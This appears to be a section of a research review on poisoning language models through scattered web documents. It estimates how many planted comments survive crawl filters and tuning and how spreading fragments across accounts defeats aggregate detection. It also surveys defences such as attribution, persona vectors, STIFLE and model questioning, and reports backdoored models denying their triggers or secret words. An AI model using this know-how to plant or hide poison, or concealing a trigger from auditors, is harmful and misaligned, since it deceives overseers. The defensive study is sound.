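Graf and colleagues used a method they call HALFLIFE to estimate that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. They scanned 181,857 archived pages, found comments on 3.4% of them, and replaced real comments in copies of those pages with short question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words. Filtering removed far more of the altered pages than text extraction did. The simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three.

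An attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the corpus, but most would stop at once because the page has no comment section. The attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which makes the attack look easier. But the 3.4% of pages with a comment section include some where a stranger can't post freely. In a related sample, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account.

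Deduplication made no difference to the result, probably because the program compared whole pages, and a short comment hardly changes how similar two pages are. The test was also mild, because a sample contains fewer copies of any page than the full archive does, and the researchers did not test removing repeated passages.

Whether a comment survives the filters seems to depend mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not very different from the 5.5% for pages with the researchers' comments. When the researchers repeatedly revised their comments in response to the filters' results, survival did not rise significantly. So the filters do little to single out hostile text, but an attacker also seems to have little influence over which comments survive.

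Graf and colleagues looked at more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text adverts, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Text planted by buying adverts would therefore not enter a corpus made from such pages.

All of these figures come from a simulation with one pipeline. The researchers posted nothing on real sites, which may block automated comments in ways that an archived page doesn't show. Large companies may also crawl and filter differently. Each planted comment stated its message outright, while a fragment would reveal less. There is no obvious reason why filters that mainly respond to the form of a page would remove fragments more often, but nobody has measured this.

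### Rewriting as a filter

Rewriting a document can remove a poison even when the document stays in the training data. Developers increasingly have language models rewrite web text in cleaner prose or turn it into exercises. Beam's developers did this for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and used other programs and models to check the results.

Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the quality filters. They split each page into paragraphs and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

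| What the planted text contained | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| A harmful answer to a question | 70.0% |
| The trigger attached to that harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A word-for-word repetition after a trigger | 1.0% |

The paraphrases kept most of the text's content but few of its peculiarities. A backdoor that depends on an odd string would rarely survive paraphrasing, and a persona tied to such a string would lose its intended trigger.

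The effect of rewriting on a distributed poison probably depends on whether the evidence is in what the documents say or how they say it. A careful paraphrase should keep a fact such as the distance between two cities. Evidence for a persona is often in the wording, such as a nineteenth-century bird name or the tone of a complaint about a late bus. A model told to write like Wikipedia might modernise the name and make the complaint neutral. Rewriting could therefore remove much of a persona while leaving a hidden fact almost intact. This is a guess from the pattern in the table, because the experiment used only explicit claims and strings.

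Paraphrasing one paragraph at a time also can't reveal the poison, because the paraphrasing model never processes two fragments together. In the method of Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, a model read a whole training set and wrote out what its documents implied.

### What random loss does to a poison

Some poisons work with any large enough set of fragments, while others need particular ones. Any three distances usually locate City 50337. In the parity task, any eight sums determine all eight hidden values if none can be derived from the others, so it doesn't matter which other sums are missing. A plan of several steps needs particular fragments, because the first and last steps don't connect without the middle one.

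If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *N* attempts deliver about *pN* documents. When a poison needs only a certain number of fragments to get through, an attacker can make up for a low *p* with more attempts. At a success rate of 0.13%, it would take about 112,000 attempts to deliver the 145 weak documents that brought the ideal reader to even odds.

Near the threshold, chance alone could decide whether the poison works. If 145 documents are expected to get through, the actual number would fall between about 121 and 169 in 95% of cases. In the same calculation, 120 documents left the probability of the attacker's hypothesis at 8%, and 170 raised it to 92%. With 200 expected documents, the range would be roughly 172 to 228, and the poison would succeed almost regardless of which fragments were lost. Real training follows this calculation only loosely, but this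 kind of poison should generally tolerate random losses once there is a surplus of documents.

Now suppose that the model needs *k* particular fragments and the attacker makes one attempt with each. The chance that all of them arrive is p^k. For three fragments at 0.13%, that is less than 1 in 400 million. With *c* attempts for each fragment, the chance that at least one copy of every fragment arrives is

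(1 − (1 − p)^c)^k

Three fragments would then need about 1,200 attempts each for an even chance. Repetition can make up for the losses, but it also makes the fragments easier to find. A single copy of each fragment is unlikely to be enough anyway. In the experiment with a chain of false mathematical links, the model saw each link 70 times in a small dataset and still never completed the chain.

Fragments on the same site will often survive or disappear together, which makes things harder for the attacker. A blocklist removes a whole site at once, and Li and colleagues found that on about a quarter of web domains, at least 60% of the surviving pages came from a single extractor. Because losses are not independent, the number of surviving fragments will vary more than the calculation suggests.

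Filters can also change the balance between kinds of fragments. Teaching a model a narrow allegiance requires both evidence for the allegiance and contrasting examples, like the refusals in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. If one kind tended to appear on science pages and the other on gossip sites, topic mixing would keep more of the first, and the model might learn a broader or weaker disposition than the attacker intended. Someone could search a public corpus such as FineWeb to see which fragments remained, but Penedo and colleagues point out that many developers keep their pretraining data private even when they release their models' weights.

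## Detecting a poison that shows only in aggregate

A filter that reads one document at a time has little to find in a distributed poison, so a defender has to add up weak signs across many documents. Suppose a program gives every document a suspicion score for one latent, such as "the writer favours company A". Among ordinary documents the scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Fragments score higher by *d* on average. If a pool of *m* documents contains *n* fragments, they raise the pool's total score by *nd*. Chance makes the total vary by about √m, because most of the random ups and downs cancel. The total therefore stands out by this many standard deviations:

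z = nd/√m

With *d* at 0.1, a fragment outscores an ordinary document only about 53% of the time. But in a pool made up entirely of 1,000 such fragments, *z* is about 3.2, a value that would occur by chance in about one pool in 1,300. If the same 1,000 fragments are in a pool of a million documents, *z* is 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Finding the right pile

The defender needs to group the corpus so that the fragments fall together, for instance by website, account, supplier or date. An attacker can respond by spreading the fragments across many groups. If 100 accounts each post ten of the 1,000 fragments, *z* is only about 0.3 for each account. Grouping by date might still work if the accounts all posted in the same week, but if that week's group also contains 9,000 ordinary documents, *z* is only 1.

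Grouping also creates a problem, because documents from one source resemble each other even when nobody has planted them. A travel writer who likes France will praise it repeatedly. If the scores of any two documents from the same source have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the total for 1,000 documents rises from about 32 to 105, and *z* drops from 3.2 to 0.95. More fragments from that source barely help the defender, since *z* can't rise above d/√0.01, which is 1. A fair test has to compare a travel blog with other travel blogs, and even then a mild planted preference may fall within the normal range.

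The defender also has to choose a latent to score. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim can test many latents, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise. The table shows the thresholds that keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, and how many fragments with *d* at 0.1 are then needed for a 50% chance of detection. These figures are for fragments grouped with no other documents, with independent scores.

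| Tests | Threshold for *z* | Fragments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 270 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 | 1,950 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 2,800 |
| 10 billion | 6.8 | 4,600 |

Ten billion tests would cover 10,000 latents in each of a million sources. Running that many tests raises the number of fragments needed only about seventeenfold. Computing 10,000 scores for every document would be a much greater burden. Many of the alarms would also be real patterns with innocent causes, and somebody would have to investigate them. Changing the threshold wouldn't help if the attacker's latent weren't among the 10,000 tested.

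### Adding up weak evidence in practice

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that weak evidence adds up. An assistant model wrote lists of numbers under a hidden instruction to love either owls or trains. Amram then used the base model, the version that had only been pretrained, to measure how probable each list was after an introduction describing an owl-loving assistant and after one describing a train-loving assistant. The difference between the two log probabilities is the log of the likelihood ratio, so adding these differences over several lists is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios, as an ideal reader would.

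Amram reports the results as AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random sample from one source above a random sample from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.62 for single lists and 0.96 for sets of thirty. If each list were an independent piece of evidence, an AUC of 0.62 for one list would imply about 0.95 for thirty, which nearly matches the measured value.

A second test was closer to what an auditor would want. The hidden instruction gave the assistant a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. The assistant then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do with too much change from a cashier, and Amram filtered out any answer that looked harmful or unusual. Across thirty answers, the base model distinguished this assistant from one with no hidden instruction with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, shown the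 answers and asked which assistant had written them, scored 0.48, and the model that had written them scored 0.36. So an AI reviewer can miss a signal that is present in the probabilities.

The method also failed to distinguish lists of numbers written with a secret wish to harm from lists written with a secret wish for friendship. It could distinguish owl lovers from eagle lovers in ordinary text, but not when their instructions also told them not to mention the animal. More importantly for detecting a distributed poison, Amram supplied both descriptions, and all thirty samples in a set came from the same source. A defender checking a web corpus doesn't have the descriptions or documents already sorted by source.

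### Tracing a behaviour back to its documents

A defender who has already noticed a suspicious behaviour can work backwards. Training data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour. The direct way is to remove one document, train the model again and see what changes, which is far too expensive to repeat for every document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

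f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) · qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here θ is the model's weights, θ₋ᵢ is the weights it would have had without document *i*, *f* is a number that measures the behaviour, and *N* is the number of training documents. The gradient *gᵢ* describes how the model's error on document *i* changes with each weight, and *q* is the gradient of *f*. The Hessian *H* describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. Its inverse gives more importance to weight changes that raise the error on the rest of the data only slightly. A document has a large influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also affects the behaviour.

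*H* has a row and a column for every weight, so for a small model with 67 million weights it would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, but they still need a gradient for every training document.

Even a good approximation of influence is unreliable for finding fragments whose individual influences are tiny. In the pool of a million documents with 1,000 fragments, suppose that a fragment's estimated influence is on average only 0.1 standard deviations above an ordinary document's. The 10,000 highest-ranked documents would contain about 13 fragments, compared with 10 in a random selection, and removing them would leave the poison almost intact. Redundancy makes detection harder still, because removing one fragment may change nothing if 999 others support the same latent. Each fragment can therefore have an influence near zero although the group has a large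 effect.

### Scattered evidence about grammar

The closest test of whether attribution can recover scattered evidence concerns grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 67 million weights on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena, using pairs of sentences in which only one is correct. For example, "Only Bill would ever complain" is correct, but "Even Bill would ever complain" is not.

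For each phenomenon, the researchers used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that contained it, which in this example had "only" somewhere before a word like "ever" or "any". They ranked the remaining sentences by estimated influence and called the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus, the indirect evidence. Then they retrained the models from scratch without these 60,000 sentences and tested them on pairs they hadn't used for the ranking. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

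| Phenomenon | Accuracy with all the data | Without the random sentences | Without the indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" with words like "ever" | 82% | 84% | 42% |
| "This sketch", not "this sketches" | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| "The woman cleans", not "the women cleans" | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55% | 51% | 6% |

Removing the indirect evidence lowered performance more than removing random sentences for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The average extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The evidence was also specific to each phenomenon, since the median loss was 11.4 points after removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence and 0.3 points after removing another phenomenon's.

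For five phenomena, the corpus contained at least 60,000 direct examples, and removing 60,000 of those instead did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. If the same holds for other kinds of learning, a developer who deletes only the documents that state an unwanted fact may leave more influential ones behind.

So attribution can find useful evidence that no one would pick out by subject, but this test was much easier than detecting an attack would be. Dai and colleagues knew which behaviour to trace and had at least 307 test pairs for each phenomenon. The evidence was natural and plentiful, and nobody had tried to hide it. It often contained part of the relevant grammatical structure, at a median of 4.7 times the rate in random sentences, whereas fragments about breakfast and music may have no structure in common.

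The influence was also fairly concentrated. In the two phenomena where the researchers tried a smaller cut, removing the top 20,000 sentences did about 60% as much damage as removing 60,000. A poison made of equally weak fragments would not be concentrated in this way. Nobody planted the sentences, so there is no list of the true evidence to check the ranking against. The experiment shows that the ranking found sentences that matter, but not how many it missed.

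Scoring took 190 hours on a mid-range data-centre chip. Confirming the scores by retraining took about 5,700 hours on a more powerful chip, even though the models were tiny. A developer could perhaps run the scoring for a large model, but could seldom retrain one repeatedly.

Banerjee and Aarne list retrieving the poisoned data for a known behaviour as an open problem. They consider it more tractable than general filtering because there may be few catastrophic behaviours to look for. For instance, a defender could start with loyalty to each major government or technology company and trace any sign of it.

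### Persona directions

A defender worried about a hidden persona can compute a suspicion score from the model's activations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes one method. The researchers give the original model system prompts that call for a trait and others that call for its opposite, combining each prompt with 30 questions. They record the activations at one layer just before the model would answer, then average them for each of the two sets of prompts. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents the trait. They measure how far the model has moved along this direction at each checkpoint of fine-tuning.

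The same kind of direction can score data. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Chen and colleagues called these directions persona vectors and showed in 2025 that they can identify fine-tuning data that will give a model a chosen persona. *Concept Influence* combines them with the gradients used in attribution. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that data which pushed a model further along an "evil" direction made it express the trait more strongly after fine-tuning. Answers written in the voice of an evil character pushed it further than incorrect advice did. A person could have spotted both kinds of data, though, so these results are weak evidence about whether the method works on harmless fragments.

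*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that directions extracted early in pretraining still steer the same traits in the finished assistant. A developer might therefore be able to take a direction from an early checkpoint and use it to score the remaining training text.

This screening covers only the traits that somebody thought to include, and a direction for "evil" may not detect a fondness for one company. The result may also depend on how the model is trained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code moved a 32-billion-weight model along a persona direction, but fine-tuning all the weights on the same data did not. A trial run with LoRA could therefore mislead a developer who plans to fine-tune all the weights. Finding a direction also doesn't give a developer a way to make the model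 safe. In another experiment that the paper cites, steering a smaller model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, though with only one run per setting.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a dataset's effect without choosing a direction first. They ran the original model on the dataset, averaged its activations, and added that average to the model's activations while it answered questions such as what its favourite animal was. The datasets seemed unrelated to their targets, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything wrong with them. The table shows the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target.

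| Target | Original model | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction of the change for three of the four targets, but it badly underestimated the change for Reagan. On Qwen3-14B it took about a fifth to a quarter as much computing time as fine-tuning. The researchers tried a range of strengths for the added average and reported the best result. A defender who doesn't already know the answer couldn't choose the strength this way.

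Every example in these datasets came from the biased source, and the researchers left mixed data for later work. Mixing especially weakens a method based on an average, because a thousand fragments diluted in a million documents would shift the average only a thousandth as much as they would alone. This method therefore also needs the corpus sorted first.

### Training a trial model on a slice

A defender can also train a trial model on one slice of the data, such as everything from one supplier. Training combines the evidence scattered across the documents, and the defender then examines the resulting model. But the model learns many things from any slice, and the defender may not know which of them to test for.

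Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way round this for subliminal learning. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets that all come from the same teacher but cover different tasks. A hidden trait should change the weights in nearly the same way every time, while the skills should vary with the task. Their method, STIFLE, looks for the most consistent change, using the formula

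û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average change in the weights across the datasets, and *S* describes how the changes vary from one dataset to another. In the simplest case, the formula divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose three datasets move the model by 2, 10 and 6 units in a direction for coding skill, and by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units in a direction for love of owls. The average change is six times as large for coding, but dividing by the variance gives about 0.6 for coding and 150 for owls, so the smaller, steadier change toward owls dominates.

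The defender can then amplify the change and check which topics appear in the model's answers. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using teacher models with a preference for particular animals, models with the amplified change mentioned the animal in answers about other things. Removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

Unlike most of the alternatives, STIFLE doesn't require the defender to name the trait. It does require several datasets from one source, all carrying the trait. It also produces a direction even when there is nothing to find, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues argue that missing a trait that transfers inconsistently matters little, because it won't appear reliably in the finished model.

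That argument is weaker for a distributed poison, whose slices may have no effect until a model trains on them together. Suppose one slice gives the distance from City 50337 only to Sydney and another only to Nairobi. A model trained on either slice alone couldn't identify the city as Paris, though one trained on enough such slices might. The models trained on single slices would also share no change that pointed to Paris.

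Slices can also look harmless alone because the clean data that would bring out their effect is missing. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean examples of the same kind brought out a hidden trait. They warn that testing poisoned examples alone can greatly underestimate their effect, which may undermine any safety method that audits data in isolation.

A defender can test each slice by training one trial model on the slice plus clean data of the same type, and another on the clean data alone. The questions put to both models should include anything unusually common in the slice, such as a user name or a subject, because the trait may appear only with that cue. This at least doubles the number of training runs, and the defender still has to guess which clean data will provide the contrast. If a poison spans several slices, the defender also has to test combinations. With 100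 slices there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so testing them all soon becomes impractical.

### Tests on poisons that look clean

Researchers have tested several defences on data whose content does not reveal the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test, which used the short, filtered answers that had made models express fondness for the United Kingdom, and similar datasets for Catholicism, Stalin and Ronald Reagan. In a typical example, the request is to explain what an API is, and the answer is "A software intermediary."

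The researchers tried 11 defences. An AI judge that was told the target and how the attack worked caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target. After training on the data the judge had passed, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion in 66% of answers, compared with 64% when the researchers had simply removed a random tenth of the data. Having another model paraphrase every training answer reduced the rate to 44%.

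Four of these defences had little chance of working in the main experiments. They look for examples that differ from the rest of the dataset, but every example was poisoned, so there was no clean majority to differ from.

Another defence was a classifier trained on real samples of the poison. It identified the right target, or the absence of one, about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. As a filter for single examples, it failed for three of the four targets, but even a classifier this weak could be useful in aggregate. If it labelled 30% of pro-UK examples and 20% of clean ones as pro-UK, it would apply that label to about 300 of 1,000 pro-UK examples from one supplier, compared with 200 of 1,000 clean ones. The standard deviation due to chance is only about 13, so the supplier would stand out by nearly eight standard deviations. However, a defender would rarely have real samples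 of the poison to train such a classifier on. Draganov and colleagues also recommend audits of whole data distributions, provenance records and tests of the finished model.

A document's content can even be misleading about what a model will learn from it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. An AI judge kept only the faithful paraphrases. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of them, another copy of the model chose dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher model.

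The result was almost the same, at 18 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. A score based on the documents' content would have counted these sentences as evidence against a love of dolphins. The effect was strong for dolphins and eagles but small or uncertain for three other animals. The teacher and student were always the same model.

Fragments that a person can read were easier to catch than these subliminal signals, as long as the judge knew what to look for. Draganov and colleagues also tested their defences on the dataset of harmless facts about Hitler. The informed judge removed all of it and only 0.07% of clean examples. Counting unusual words also worked. On a dataset about Israeli dishes, the judge again caught everything, but counting unusual words caught nothing. The defender's main difficulty with such fragments is working out what they point to together.

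### Asking the model

A finished model can sometimes describe what it has learned, as when GPT-3.5 named the hidden city. Questioning the model takes very little effort and no access to the training data. The question can be open-ended, so the defender doesn't have to specify what the model might have learned.

Draganov and colleagues asked models fine-tuned on their pro-Reagan data questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and used GPT-5 to judge whether something was off. GPT-5 flagged the poisoned model in 100% of evaluations and a clean model in 30%. Because these rates are far apart, the false alarms matter less if an auditor compares many answers from the suspect model with many from a clean one. An automated auditor that held longer conversations with the models could barely distinguish the poisoned model from the clean one.

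Questioning did much worse when the sentiment depended on a trigger. The researchers also built models that favoured Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan, and direct questions seldom revealed anything odd about them. Similarly, in the earlier results, one Gemma model couldn't report its trigger and another denied knowing its secret word. A denial is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, while an admission is more useful because the defender can check it by testing the behaviour and then trace the data behind it.

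### What records can add

Provenance records say where each training document came from and what happened to it afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing a stable address and a timestamp for web text, and recording which model wrote any model-generated text. They also recommend logging every filter and change in storage that nobody can alter undetected. They say they know of no technique that detects subliminal learning, Phantom Transfer or backdoors that a model infers for itself. Amram's method and STIFLE now partly address this for subliminal learning, but both need to know which documents belong together, which provenance records can show.

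Records also let an investigator identify and question the person or model that wrote the data. Gisler and colleagues point out that testing the model that wrote the data may work where inspecting the data fails. For example, a teacher model with a preference for dolphins will readily show it when questioned, even if its paraphrases don't.

Records are less informative for web pages, because a timestamp and an address don't show that one person controls 100 accounts, or why an article was written. An attacker may not have to write anything. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes work by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who influenced a model by choosing which examples to keep from an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers. Every example in such a set could be genuine and have an innocent origin. Only a record of the selection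 would reveal the interference, and an outside supplier might not provide one.

### A poison that looks like nature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in an image classifier's training set and left the correct labels in place. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat". A photograph of a cat in a hat is unusual but plausible. In another case, adding a tennis ball to a picture made the classifier label it "tennis ball", even though nobody had tampered with the training data.

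The same ambiguity exists in text. A thousand articles that praise one company might come from a campaign or from satisfied customers, and the text could be the same in either case.

Khaddaj and colleagues explicitly assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output changes when the training set gains one more example with that feature. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would then have no reason to single out the backdoor. In eight attacks on a small image classifier, their scores ranked poisoned pictures above clean ones with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.96. In one attack, removing the highest-scoring tenth of the data and retraining raised the model's accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 20% to 85%.

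That assumption suits a conspicuous trigger much better than a mild persona. Many patterns in a corpus, such as the difference between English and French, affect a language model more than a slight preference for one company does. The method also required training 100,000 models for each experiment, which is feasible only for tiny classifiers. It failed at first on one attack with many poisoned pictures, because half of them were enough for the attack to work and adding one more made no difference. The researchers had to train on smaller samples to see the effect. A large, redundant set of fragments would raise the same problem.

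A defender has two better replies. One is to use information from outside the documents. The argument applies only to patterns in the data, so a defender could still learn from payment records or server logs that a single organisation wrote all thousand articles. The other is to correct the model's behaviour without settling whether anyone intended it. A developer who finds that a model steers customers towards one company can do this just as they would correct a bias that came from ordinary web text. This works for a bias that shows up in testing, but if an allegiance appears only in rare circumstances, the developer would first have to come across those circumstances.

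## Whether larger models make the attack easier

Companies keep training larger models on more text, so an attacker who plants documents today may be aiming at a model that doesn't exist yet. Whether size helps the attacker depends on four quantities that needn't change together:

- how well the model infers a latent from scattered evidence
- how many documents the attack needs
- how much of the effect survives post-training
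- how well the defender's tools work.

A larger model might infer the hidden persona or allegiance from the scattered documents more reliably but also lose more of it in post-training, in which case the attacker might gain nothing.

### Skill at inferring latents

*Connecting the Dots* compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on four of its five tasks, leaving out the functions task because fine-tuning GPT-4 cost too much. GPT-4 did better on all four, although the researchers had chosen the training settings using only GPT-3.5. For the two similar coins, all eight GPT-4 models gave probabilities that showed the right bias, compared with 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

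On most tasks, GPT-4 learned the training exercises no better than the smaller model. Its average error on distances was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for the smaller model, but it was no better at predicting new coin flips, function outputs or parities. It was still better at answering questions about the facts underlying the exercises. The researchers warn that the two models may also differ in architecture and fine-tuning method, and they recommend a study within one model family.

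In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) carried out a study of this kind. They arranged eight invented entities, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", in a family tree. The training text gave only properties of single entities and never described the tree. Two entities in the same pair shared six properties, those in neighbouring pairs shared four, and the rest shared two.

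One entity also had an extra property, "chubbles bragely", and the researchers measured whether the model extended it to the other member of the pair. They compared the property's log probability with that of extra properties belonging to more distant entities. A difference of 1 means the model assigns the close relative's property about 2.7 times the probability. The difference disappeared when they removed the shared properties, so the model must have inferred the family tree from them.

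Sobotka and colleagues mixed the same facts into the continued pretraining of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. In both families, the larger models showed less of this inference. They also memorised the facts faster, and the researchers suggest that a model able to store every fact separately benefits less from grouping them. This fits the toy-model results, in which wider networks memorised more. However, each model kept the learning rate from its original training, so size may not explain the whole trend.

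More pretraining had the opposite effect. When the researchers added the facts to later checkpoints of the same model, those checkpoints generally inferred the family tree more strongly. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the two effects may partly cancel, but the experiment didn't vary size and pretraining together.

Invented words also keep a large model from using its existing knowledge, which is probably what helps it most. GPT-3.5 could identify Paris but mistook Ankara for Istanbul. A model that knows more about obscure cities and companies has more latents it could infer. More capable models are therefore probably better at inferring latents they already know, while extra size alone may make a model worse at discovering an unfamiliar structure. Size may matter less for how far a persona spreads, since Mukherjee and colleagues' five models, with 7 to 14 billion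 weights, all fell close to the same line.

### The number of documents

Early studies trained models of different sizes on the same poisoned data and compared the effects. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), the poisoned data trained models to label negative texts as positive. A model with 770 million parameters did so 40% of the time, while models with 3 billion and 11 billion did so almost every time. A second experiment used poisoned data meant to make models produce random or repetitive text, and the largest model was the least affected.

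In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) looked for a more general pattern by fine-tuning 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. One set, which resembled an attempt to plant a preference, mixed excerpts from books with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, written in the style of a Fox News presenter.

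Larger models generally became more biased, and the trend was statistically significant after four passes through the data. If the researchers used natural logarithms, bias would increase by about 0.09 more, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a model ten times as large. The trend was stronger for compliance with harmful requests. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, the trend was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

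Google's Gemma 2 models showed the reverse pattern on the first two datasets, with larger versions learning less of the unwanted behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this could be due to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually vulnerable. A model's size alone therefore doesn't determine how easily someone can poison it. The poisoned examples displayed the bias openly and made up at least 0.5% of the data, so these results provide little evidence about poisoning with rare documents that are each harmless.

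Later work poisoned a much smaller share of the data, and did so during pretraining. The number of poisoned documents needed for the gibberish backdoor stayed nearly constant as models grew. Souly and colleagues argue that this makes larger models easier to attack, because their larger corpora offer more places to plant the same number of documents.

Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes to prefer one company in a pair. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They held out 20 texts per pair for testing and measured how often a model gave the text that favoured the chosen company a higher probability than the same text with the names swapped. Clean models did this slightly more than half the time.

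When poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, it raised this rate by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model, with 65 million weights, and by 11.2 points in the largest, with 1.3 billion. But the researchers trained every model on about 40 tokens per weight, so the largest one also received 20 times as much poison.

Most of the difference between model sizes disappears when the models are compared at similar amounts of poison. The largest model saw about 520,000 poisoned tokens at the 0.001% share, and the smallest saw about 260,000 at the 0.01% share, where its preference rose by 9.5 points. These similar amounts had similar effects, even though the models differed in size and in how much clean text they saw. At the 0.1% share, preference rose by between 18.6 and 20.7 points at every size, possibly because the effect had reached its limit.

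A larger model may have a clearer advantage when evidence is rare. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added new tasks to the pretraining text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex. The researchers explain this with a simplified network that has room for a limited number of features. The value of each feature is

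u = π · λ

Here π is how often a feature's task appears, and λ is how much the feature helps with that task. The network keeps the features with the highest values. A feature that helps with one example in 100,000 must be 1,000 times as useful each time to be worth as much as one that helps with one in 100. A larger network can also keep features with lower values.

The simplified networks also showed how networks forget rare tasks. A small network learned something each time the rare task appeared, then lost it while training on common tasks. A larger network had already learned the common tasks well, so training on them changed its weights less. It could build on what it had kept from earlier appearances of the rare task, even when those appearances were 1,280 training steps apart.

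Fragments in a web corpus would be separated by long gaps too, so a larger model could be better at accumulating them. But Sobotka and colleagues had to put their facts in every batch, because in early tests, models that saw the facts less often didn't even memorise them. As models grow, poisons that state their message seem to need about the same number of documents or fewer. No experiment has measured how that number changes for fragments.

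### Survival through post-training

Graf and colleagues then gave every model the same instruction tuning on clean data. They tried poison written as a chat transcript, as a labelled question and answer, and as plain text without labels. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the preference when it made up 0.1% of the tokens.

| Weights | Transcript, before tuning | Transcript, after tuning | Question and answer, after tuning | No labels, after tuning |
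|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.3 |

With transcripts, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, the model with 709 million weights kept 4%, and the largest kept 14%, so the decline isn't smooth. At the two lower shares of poison, the largest model kept about 18% and 21%. Each pair of companies had only 20 test texts, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

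The unlabelled text is the format most like an ordinary web comment. Before tuning, it worked about as well as the other formats, but in the two largest models almost none of the effect remained after tuning. An attacker who chose this format to avoid filters might therefore lose the effect when the model is tuned.

Graf and colleagues report the decline but did not test what caused it. Larger models may have learned more from the same tuning data, so the same procedure changed them more, or they may distinguish more sharply between chats and web text. The researchers tested the tuned models in a chat format, so a preference could have survived in other kinds of text without appearing in the results.

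The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents worked more often in larger models. With a file path as the trigger and 32 attempts per request, the finished agents produced the attacker's command on 13.1% of requests at 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With the rare characters as the trigger, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. All three models had trained on the same amount of text and poison.

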